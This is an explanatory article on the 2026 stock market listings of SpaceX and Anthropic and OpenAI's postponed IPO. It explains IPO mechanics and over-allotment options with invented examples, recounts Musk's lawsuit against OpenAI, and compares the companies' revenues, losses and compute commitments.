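# The 2026 stock market listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

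## The three companies and how a US stock listing works

In 2026 three American companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. As of 6 December 2026, two have done so. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that took over Elon Musk's xAI in February, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. Anthropic followed on 19 November. OpenAI sent its paperwork to the regulator in June but then postponed its listing, which it now expects in the first half of 2027.

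An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The shares then trade on an exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. SpaceX and Anthropic have completed their IPOs, and each set a record for size. SpaceX raised $75 billion, passing the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The SpaceX and Anthropic figures leave out extra shares that the banks bought afterwards.

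### The companies

Musk runs SpaceX, which was founded in 2002. It launches satellites and people on its Falcon 9 rockets and sells internet access through Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites in low orbit. SpaceX gained its AI business by merging with xAI, Musk's AI company, in a deal that valued the two together at $1.25 trillion, and has since renamed xAI. AI brings in little of its revenue so far. *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026) cited an estimate that 2026 revenue would approach $20 billion, most of it from rockets and Starlink, with less than $1 billion from xAI.

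Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models and sells them mainly for coding and other professional work. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) described Claude as the rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In May, private investors put $65 billion into the company at a valuation of $965 billion.

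OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It is also a public benefit corporation. In March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When the company filed to go public in June, its finance chief told the Associated Press that a listing was attractive because public markets are "much bigger than the private markets" (Fortune, 2026). At the end of June, Dina (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI might delay the listing to 2027, and Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview (Ma, 2026). The company now aims to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026).

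### The contest as the press described it

The three chief executives share a past at OpenAI, which Musk left in 2018 and Amodei in 2020, and in May and June the press wrote about the listings as a race between them. The Financial Times, in *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs set to test limits of AI boom*, described them as battling over Wall Street's "deepest pools of capital". People involved in the deals told the paper that executives were weighing how much they could raise across all three without overstretching the market. The Week's *Who will win the AI IPO race between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI?* suggested that the competition for cash could decide who wins the AI era. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, some analysts thought the order of listing could be decisive because investors might not want two major AI offerings at once.

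One investor with stakes in all three companies saw no shortage of cash, telling the Financial Times that money market funds, where people park spare cash, held almost $8 trillion, so SpaceX's $75 billion would absorb about 1% of it. The Financial Times itself cautioned that public shareholders might be less tolerant of the companies' losses than private backers had been. That same month, Anthropic had agreed to spend $15 billion a year on data centers and computing power from its rival SpaceX, which made it SpaceX's biggest customer.

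The $3.6 trillion in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) is the combined value of the three companies, but a company sells only part of itself in an IPO. SpaceX sold shares worth roughly 4% of the valuation it was seeking. The Financial Times still expected the three sales together to push US IPO fundraising well past the record of $156 billion, set in 2021. SpaceX and Anthropic passed that record without OpenAI, raising about $179 billion between them, including the extra shares the banks bought.

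### From draft prospectus to first trade

A company starts a listing by hiring underwriters, the banks that market the shares, take orders, and buy the shares from the company to resell them. They also examine the company and prepare its filings, and the process typically takes several months, according to the broker Charles Schwab. A very large sale needs many banks. SpaceX lined up five American banks for senior roles, Lipschultz and Ludlow reported, and put others in charge of orders from particular regions, such as Barclays for the UK and Royal Bank of Canada for Canada.

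The company then confidentially submits a draft of its prospectus (Form S-1) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of securities. The prospectus sets out the company's finances, risks and share terms. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it before making it public. A company that decides against listing at this stage has not had to show its accounts to competitors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that its filing gave it "the option to go public", and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. OpenAI announced its own filing a week later in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), explaining that it expected the news to leak, had not decided on timing, and had plans that were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

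SEC staff will review a draft privately only if the company commits to publishing its prospectus and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the round of presentations to investors. The SEC states this condition in *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, and the law firm White & Case (2025) advised clients that it still applied after the SEC widened the procedure in 2025.

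Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, so under the rule its road show could not start before 10 November, as the forecasting firm FutureSearch worked out in *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* The accounts in that prospectus ran to 30 June and became too old to use on 12 November, so Anthropic also had to add third-quarter figures before it could set a price. FutureSearch put the earliest realistic pricing date at 18 or 19 November, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November.

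A company can meet investors well before the road show. In "testing-the-waters" sessions, it sounds out large investors while its prospectus is still confidential. SpaceX planned such briefings for April. On the road show itself, the banks start with an estimated price range and narrow it as they learn how much stock investors want, according to the broker TD Ameritrade. Investors' orders are not yet binding at this stage. The banks record each one in a list called the book, with the number of shares and often the highest price the investor would pay.

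The company and its underwriters usually set a single offer price the evening before trading starts, based on the orders investors have placed. The underwriters sell the new shares at that price, but no sale is lawful until the SEC has declared the registration effective. Both steps took place on 11 June for SpaceX and on 18 November for Anthropic.

If investors order more shares than the company is selling, the banks decide how many each investor gets, which is called the allocation. TD Ameritrade says that in a typical IPO about 90% of the shares go to institutions such as pension funds and about 10% to individuals. Lipschultz and Ludlow report that SpaceX considered giving individuals as much as 30%, and Revell reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% for them.

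Then the exchange opens trading at the price that balances the orders to buy and sell, which can be far from the offer price. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) that Anthropic's shares were offered at $83, first traded at $111.50 and ended the day at $97.17. By the close, investors who had bought at the offer price were up 17%, while those who had bought at the opening price were down 13%. The company receives nothing from these trades. It gets its money when the offering closes and the underwriters pay for the shares, which happened one business day after the first trade in both cases.

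Founders, employees and early investors usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a set period after the listing. This period can run from three to 24 months, according to the broker RBC Direct Investing. The lock-up reduces the float, the portion of a company's stock that outside investors can freely trade. When the lock-up ends, a large number of shares can come to market at once.

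### New shares and existing shares

An IPO can include both new and existing shares. The company creates the new shares for the sale and receives the proceeds, and earlier shareholders end up with a smaller percentage of a company that has more cash. Proceeds from existing shares go to the owners who sell them, such as early investors, not to the company.

Nearly all the shares sold in Anthropic's listing were new. Anthropic (2026) reported at the closing that it had sold about 1,103 million new shares, while existing holders had sold about 24 million. Buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and about $2 billion to the existing holders, before fees.

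In *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), SpaceX reported its own gross proceeds as about $85.7 billion and named no selling shareholders. The 638.9 million shares in the offering come to $86.25 billion at $135 each, and SpaceX did not explain the difference in that announcement.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells 100 million new shares at an offer price of $50, and the shares close at $60 on their first day.

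- Proceeds: 100 million × $50 = $5 billion, before the underwriters take their fee.
- First-day return: ($60 − $50) ÷ $50 = 20%.
- "Money left on the table": ($60 − $50) × 100 million = $1 billion.

The last figure is the first-day price gain multiplied by the number of shares sold. That gain went to the investors who received an allocation, but in principle the company could have had it by charging $60 a share. At that price, it would have needed to sell only 83.3 million shares to raise its $5 billion. It sold 16.7 million more than that, worth $1 billion at the closing price.

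The company probably could not have collected the full amount. Only some of the shares change hands on the first day, and the banks could not have sold all 100 million at the price a few eager buyers will pay for part of the stock. A somewhat low price also helps the company by attracting orders and making a failed sale less likely. Movements in the whole market affect the first-day return too. Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's gain came on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. The same offer price might have produced a different return on a calmer day.

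### The over-allotment option

Most US listings also give the underwriters an over-allotment option, or greenshoe, which is the right to buy extra shares, usually 15% of the sale, at the offer price. Capital FM's *SpaceX IPO raised $10bn more than thought* presented it as a way for banks to sell more shares than planned when demand is high. The mechanism also lets banks support the share price if it falls. Both uses depend on the banks selling the extra shares in the offering, before they know which way the price will go.

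In the invented example, the option covers 15 million shares. The banks sell 115 million shares to investors at $50, although the company is issuing only 100 million. They borrow the other 15 million, typically from an existing shareholder, so that all buyers receive their shares. The banks now hold $750 million from the extra sales and owe 15 million shares.

If the price rises to $60, buying those shares on the exchange would cost the banks $900 million, a loss of $150 million. Instead, they exercise the option, paying the company $750 million for 15 million new shares, and return the shares they borrowed. The company has now sold 115 million shares and raised $5.75 billion, and the money left on the table has grown to $1.15 billion.

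If the price falls to $45, the banks let the option lapse, buy the 15 million shares on the exchange for $675 million, and keep the $75 million difference. Their buying adds demand while other investors are selling, which slows the fall. The company still has its $5 billion and issues no extra shares. Once the banks have bought back the shares they owe, they have no further reason to buy.

SpaceX gave its banks a 30-day option to buy 83.3 million more shares, equal to 15% of the sale (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Anthropic's banks had an option to buy 147 million more shares, also 15% of its sale. The banks had exercised both options in full by the time the offerings closed.

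When the banks exercised their option in full, Anthropic's new shareholders lost a potential support for the share price, because the banks no longer needed to buy shares on the exchange to cover those they owed, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026). The stock was already down almost 10% before the market opened on 20 November, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Anthropic*. At around $87 or $88, it was still above the $83 at which the banks could buy from the company, so using the option remained cheaper.

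### Dates, February to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | SpaceX merges with xAI | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| March | OpenAI reports a $122 billion funding round | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 1 April | News breaks of SpaceX's confidential filing | Lipschultz and Ludlow |
| May | SpaceX publishes its prospectus | Financial Times |
| 28 May | Anthropic announces a $65 billion funding round | Anthropic |
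| 1 June | Anthropic announces its confidential filing | Anthropic |
| 8 June | OpenAI announces its confidential filing | OpenAI |
| 11 June | SpaceX sets its offer price at $135 | SpaceX |
| 12 June | SpaceX shares begin trading | SpaceX |
| 15 June | SpaceX closes its offering | SpaceX |
| 29 June | Press reports describe a possible OpenAI delay to 2027 | Dina |
| 12 September | Fortune publishes Altman's statement that OpenAI will not list in 2026 | Ma |
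| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | FutureSearch |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets its offer price at $83 | Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor |
| 19 November | Anthropic shares begin trading | Anthropic |
| 20 November | Anthropic closes its offering | Anthropic |
| 1 December | Press reports put OpenAI's listing in the first half of 2027 | EconoTimes |

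## How former OpenAI colleagues became rivals

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its eleven founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (now its president) and Ilya Sutskever (who became its chief scientist). They aimed to develop AI for the good of humanity, and Musk put in $38 million during the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By the spring of 2023, Musk and Dario Amodei had left, and each ran a company that competed with OpenAI.

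Musk's break with OpenAI is the better documented of the two because he sued the company in 2024. Musk, Altman and Brockman gave a jury their accounts of it at the trial in April and May 2026.

### Musk leaves, 2018

In August and September 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever spent six weeks discussing OpenAI's future structure. They could not agree on how to build the technology while keeping strong independent governance, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Pay was part of the difficulty, since the founders seemed to accept that they could not hire the best researchers on nonprofit salaries.

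In early 2018, Musk put forward two plans that would each have put him in charge. OpenAI could set up a for-profit subsidiary with him as majority owner, or it could become part of his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February. At the time, he cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work.

In court, Musk gave a different reason for leaving OpenAI. He told the jury that his co-founders had decided to start a for-profit company and would not grant him a fair share of it, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control. When they refused, they said, he stopped funding OpenAI, tried to merge it into Tesla, and then abandoned it, expecting it to fail.

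Both sides therefore agree that the founders discussed a for-profit company while Musk was still there, and that they fell out over his place in it. Musk's lawyers had a journal from those years in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry supports Musk's complaint about how his partners treated him. It is weaker evidence for his claim that OpenAI had to remain a charity, because one of his own 2018 proposals included a for-profit subsidiary under his control.

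### Amodei leaves, 2020

Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 and founded Anthropic in January 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees. The founders said they left because they disagreed with OpenAI about AI safety and the company's direction. The Financial Times described his departure, like Musk's, as acrimonious, but Amodei's did not lead to a trial, and much less of what each side said at the time is public.

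Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying that the model needed more safety testing and that the company did not want to start a dangerous race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The two companies have competed for staff as well as customers. In 2024 Anthropic hired several well-known OpenAI researchers, including Jan Leike and John Schulman.

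### Musk founds xAI and sues

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, and that August in the federal court that eventually tried the case. xAI had joined him as a plaintiff by May 2025, according to a motion OpenAI (2025) filed later that year. OpenAI's lawyers stressed that a direct competitor was helping to bring a case about a broken charitable promise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company. Under cross-examination, Musk conceded that xAI had "partly" trained its chatbot, Grok, on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation.

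Musk mainly accused Altman and Brockman of taking his $38 million and turning a charity into a for-profit venture worth $800 billion. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." OpenAI's nonprofit still owns about a quarter of the business, but Molo compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters after the verdict that OpenAI is "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", according to the Daily Journal.

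Musk had brought dozens of claims, but the case shrank considerably before trial. In August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out three of them, including two that accused OpenAI of racketeering. In October OpenAI asked her to decide four more in its favor without a trial, including the claim about the charity. She sent the case to a jury in January 2026. She wrote that Musk had shown enough evidence for jurors to consider whether Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate partner, knew of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*.

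Three claims reached the jury:

- Breach of charitable trust: Musk gave money for a charitable purpose, and OpenAI's leaders used it for something else.
- Unjust enrichment: OpenAI and its leaders kept gains that in fairness did not belong to them.
- Aiding and abetting: Microsoft helped with the breach, chiefly by investing $10 billion in 2023.

### What he asked for

Musk wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's reorganization into a for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also wanted a very large sum of money, though reports differ on the amount.

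The figure with the clearest basis is $134 billion. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, calculated that this much of OpenAI's value was traceable to Musk's donations, or roughly $3,500 for every dollar he gave. Local News Matters reported that Musk wanted this sum from all the defendants together. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, put the demand at up to $180 billion in "ill-gotten gains" from OpenAI and Microsoft. Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour in the trial's second phase, on remedies, when the clerk interrupted to announce that the jury had a verdict. OpenAI's lawyers did not need to challenge his method further, and the court never ruled on it.

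In April 2026 Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. This made the claim look less self-interested, but any money the for-profit company paid to the nonprofit would still have reduced the value of other shareholders' shares.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury decided the case on timing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, so his claim had to rest on a breach that he could not reasonably have sued over before August 2021.

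Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, when OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when Musk's direct donations stopped, and 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm. The judge had twice refused to decide the question herself because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

After 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree with OpenAI. They found that any harm to Musk had come before the deadline, The American Bazaar reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding. She still had to issue a written ruling, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

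The jurors found only that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him, or rule on one of OpenAI's other defenses, that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". Savitt insisted that it was a decision of substance, since it meant Musk had held his claims back to use as a weapon against a competitor, but the jury did not decide why Musk had waited.

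### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that the ruling would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge".

Musk's lawyers faced a difficult appeal because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge had described the evidence for this one as substantial. Fortune (2026) reported that she told the courtroom she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The trial had also covered only three claims, and Musk's other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still unresolved. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment on all claims before appealing, so as of May, Molo planned to ask the court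 for permission to appeal early. The appeal could take much longer than the trial did.

### Why the case mattered to a listing

While Musk's case was open, OpenAI could not have told investors for certain what company they were buying into or who would run it. The shares it hopes to sell are in the for-profit company that Musk wanted the court to undo, and Altman and Brockman would have been presenting that company to investors while a judge considered removing them. The possible payment was also large. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, $134 billion was about 16% of the company's value and $180 billion about 21%, although Microsoft would have paid part of either sum.

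Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, told ION Analytics for *The AI IPO derby is off to the races* that OpenAI's court victory had removed a significant overhang, the investors' term for a known threat that weighs on a share price until it is resolved. OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing on 8 June, three weeks after the verdict.

OpenAI won the case, but James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that the company left court with "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently on the public record. That record, which prospective investors can read, includes hours of trial testimony about the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023. Musk's side used this testimony to question Altman's integrity.

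### Fighting over money and customers

OpenAI has accused Musk of interfering directly with its fundraising. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered about $97 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI rejected the offer and countersued, alleging that the "sham bid" and misleading attacks in the media were meant to make it harder for the company to raise money. Gonzalez Rogers let that counterclaim proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). No court has yet ruled on the allegation. If OpenAI could prove it, this would be the clearest case of the feud affecting the company's access to capital.

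SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so some of the litigation now belongs to a company with public shareholders. On 15 June, the day SpaceX closed its share offering, another federal judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about Grok. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI improperly obtained confidential information from a former xAI engineer while recruiting him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses xAI lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026). In a third dispute, in Texas, xAI says Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone broke antitrust law. xAI settled with Apple in September but was still pursuing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

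Anthropic has fought OpenAI through advertising. In February 2026, when OpenAI was bringing ads to the free version of ChatGPT, Anthropic ran two commercials during the Super Bowl. They came from a set of four, each showing an AI assistant that interrupts a conversation to promote a fictional product. Anthropic promised that Claude would not carry ads.

The commercials were aimed at customers, but they also raised the question of how each company expects to make money, which investors would soon be asking. OpenAI pays to serve a huge number of free users, and advertising is one way to earn money from them. A capital markets lawyer told ION Analytics that much of OpenAI's pitch to investors would rest on its consumer business and the adoption of ChatGPT. Anthropic sells mainly to professionals, so it gives up less by refusing advertisements than OpenAI would.

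### Did personal rivalry set the timing?

The evidence of rivalry comes largely from one week in May. As SpaceX published its prospectus, one leak revealed that OpenAI had sped up its plans to list, and another that Anthropic was having its first profitable quarter. The Financial Times wrote that the leaks "competed for attention" with SpaceX's filing and signaled to investors that the AI companies might soon follow. That gave investors a reason to keep back some cash they might have spent on SpaceX shares. Given the history between the three men, it is easy to see the leaks as an attempt to draw attention away from Musk.

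Rob Hilmer, whose firm Goanna Capital has invested in all three companies, gave the paper a simpler explanation. He agreed that the timing was no coincidence but attributed it to market conditions. He said investors were willing to take risks, there had been few large technology listings for five years, and public markets were short of fast-growing companies. Hilmer stood to gain from successful listings, so his optimism about demand deserves some caution. His account of the timing is easier to check, and Hogan, who spoke about the market more broadly, also described a move from "hardly any IPOs to a full calendar".

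Each of the three events also has its own explanation. SpaceX had filed confidentially by 1 April and was aiming to price its shares on 11 June. Under the SEC's 15-day rule, it had to publish its prospectus by 27 May, whatever its rivals were doing. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit at the start of the week had removed the most obvious legal obstacle to an OpenAI listing. Anthropic was raising money privately, so news of a profit was useful to it whether or not SpaceX was in the headlines.

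Later events also fit poorly with the idea of a personal race. Anthropic listed five months after SpaceX, and OpenAI, whose plans had supposedly accelerated in May, put its listing off to 2027. Also in May, Anthropic became SpaceX's largest computing customer despite old grievances. The companies surely watched one another, as any three competitors would even if their chief executives had never met. They also had ordinary commercial reasons for not wanting to list last, as Hogan pointed out.

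The feud's best-documented effect on the timing of the listings was to hinder OpenAI's. For more than two years, Musk's lawsuit threatened the structure OpenAI needed to sell shares, and the company filed only after he lost.

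## What the money is for

In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's revenue was 2.6 times its level a year earlier, OpenAI's was almost three times, and Anthropic's was twelve times. All three companies still need investors' money because they must commit to compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models) years before it generates any revenue.

### Buying compute years ahead

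A data center takes years to plan, build and connect to the grid, and the firms that build them often want a tenant to sign before they borrow the money. So Anthropic has to estimate in 2026 how much its customers will use Claude in 2030. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company's compute agreements last from one to 20 years, and some of the capacity will come into service between 2028 and 2031.

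If Anthropic orders too little compute, it has to rent more at short notice. In the third quarter, it took $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If it orders too much, it still owes much of the money, as Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

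Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than Anthropic has. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. By early November, its own commitments came to about $895 billion. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend.

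Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that to meet these commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It also told investors to expect slower growth. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models already reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

### The latest accounts

SpaceX and Anthropic have published their results for July to September 2026. OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its figures come from documents it gave investors, which reporters later saw. The SpaceX figures in the table come from Gerut (2026), *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, and Boucher (2026), *SpaceX Q3 2026*. The Anthropic figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the OpenAI figures from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses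 widen*.

| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net result | Spending ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $14.6 billion | $2.8 billion profit | $4.4 billion profit | $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending planned for October to December 2026 | Gerut; Boucher |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $23.3 billion loss | About $895 billion of commitments, disclosed on 2 November 2026 | Nolan |
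| OpenAI | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss, before stock pay | Not published | About $600 billion of cash burn before a profit in 2030, a forecast reported in May 2026 | Dina; Financial Times |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. The net result also includes items such as interest, tax, and changes in the value of investments and debts. Neither measures how much cash a company used. SpaceX made a profit in a quarter when it spent $19.6 billion on equipment and buildings, while most of Anthropic's loss used no cash.

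The companies' figures for future spending are not comparable. SpaceX's figure is a plan for a single quarter, Anthropic's is the total of its signed agreements, some of which are conditional, and OpenAI's is a forecast of how much its spending will exceed its income.

### SpaceX

SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion. Starlink brought in $11.4 billion of that revenue and earned an operating profit of about $4.4 billion. The rocket business had revenue of $4.1 billion and an operating loss of $657 million. The AI business had the smallest revenue, $3.2 billion, and an operating loss of $6.36 billion, which was larger than Starlink's profit. These figures cover the present company, including xAI and the social network X, which xAI had absorbed before it merged with SpaceX.

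SpaceX lost another $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*. Its net loss shrank to $541 million in the second quarter, and it reported its first profit as a public company in the third.

AI revenue accounts for much of the change. It rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, more than Starlink's $5.25 billion. In the spring, one estimate had put xAI's revenue for the whole of 2026 at less than $1 billion. The AI business now includes X, the chatbot Grok and the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX bought. It also rents computing power to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google.

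Starlink still earned most of the operating profit, $2.37 billion out of $2.79 billion. Rockets and AI together earned about $0.4 billion, after a combined loss of $7 billion in 2025.

When a company buys a data center, it records the purchase as an asset and deducts the cost from its profit over the years it expects to use it, a charge called depreciation. SpaceX's capital spending in the third quarter was seven times its operating profit, and it plans to roughly double that spending in the fourth. Analysts expect the annual total to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, according to figures from S&P Global's Visible Alpha that Gerut cited.

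SpaceX's cash rose from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $51.3 billion at the end of September, according to its quarterly report to the regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2026). In between, it raised about $85.7 billion in its IPO, a record share sale. That will not fund its plans for long, since the cash it held at the end of September would cover less than five months of capital spending at the rate planned for the fourth quarter. SpaceX is not about to run out of money, because it also holds securities it can sell, earns money from its customers, and has borrowed in the bond market.

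### Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. The research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that compute cost the company 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Excluding stock pay and the donation charges, Anthropic still made an operating profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

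The net losses are much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of these losses came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

For example, suppose investors lend a company $100 million through notes that will convert into 10 million shares, at $10 a share. A year later, each share is worth $60.

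- Value of the notes now: 10 million × $60 = $600 million.
- Increase in what the company owes on paper: $600 million − $100 million = $500 million.
- Cash that leaves the company: none.

If the company broke even on everything else, it would report a net loss of $500 million, but its bank balance would not change. When the notes convert, the investors receive their shares and the $600 million debt comes off the company's books. The other shareholders bear a cost, because the company has issued $600 million worth of stock for $100 million. But the company agreed to those terms when it took the loan, and a higher share price does not increase the number of shares it must issue.

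Anthropic's operating loss for the first half was $693 million, so about $80 billion of its net loss arose outside its operations. The notes will cause no further charges of this kind once they have become shares. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash flow for those six months at a positive $3.9 billion. He also calculated that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

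Anthropic's future bills are a more serious concern for shareholders than these losses. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of its $895 billion in commitments in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the coming year's commitments. It has since received $91.6 billion from its IPO, before fees. Anthropic therefore has the money for the next year or two, but it needs its revenue to keep growing to pay for the years after that.

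Some reports on the filing gave smaller totals. In October, Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn reached as much as $750 billion by including leases of computing chips. The $895 billion also covers agreements Anthropic signed after September. Google's cloud business alone accounts for about $121 billion.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Its costs therefore rose by about $4.1 billion, more than its revenue did. It spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 the quarter before.

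OpenAI's adjusted operating loss leaves out some costs. One is stock pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on figures from The Wall Street Journal. Including stock pay brings the operating loss to about $13.5 billion. Paying employees in stock uses no cash, but it shrinks other shareholders' stake in the company.

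According to the same report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company's corporate business had doubled during the third quarter and now brought in more than half of its revenue. OpenAI depends less on ChatGPT's consumers than it did in the spring, and its business is becoming more like Anthropic's.

In May, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected to burn about $600 billion before turning a profit in 2030. Cash burn is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in. In October, *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) cited a later Financial Times figure of about $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. OpenAI may have cut its forecast, or the two reports may have counted different things. Neither number comes from audited accounts, and a prospectus would let investors check them.

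OpenAI would need a great deal of outside money under either forecast. The higher one, $600 billion over five years, averages $120 billion a year, about as much as the record $122 billion it raised in March. The lower one averages about $56 billion a year, and its total is about three times what Anthropic received from its IPO.

### Why OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differ because the higher one counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, while OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of those sales.

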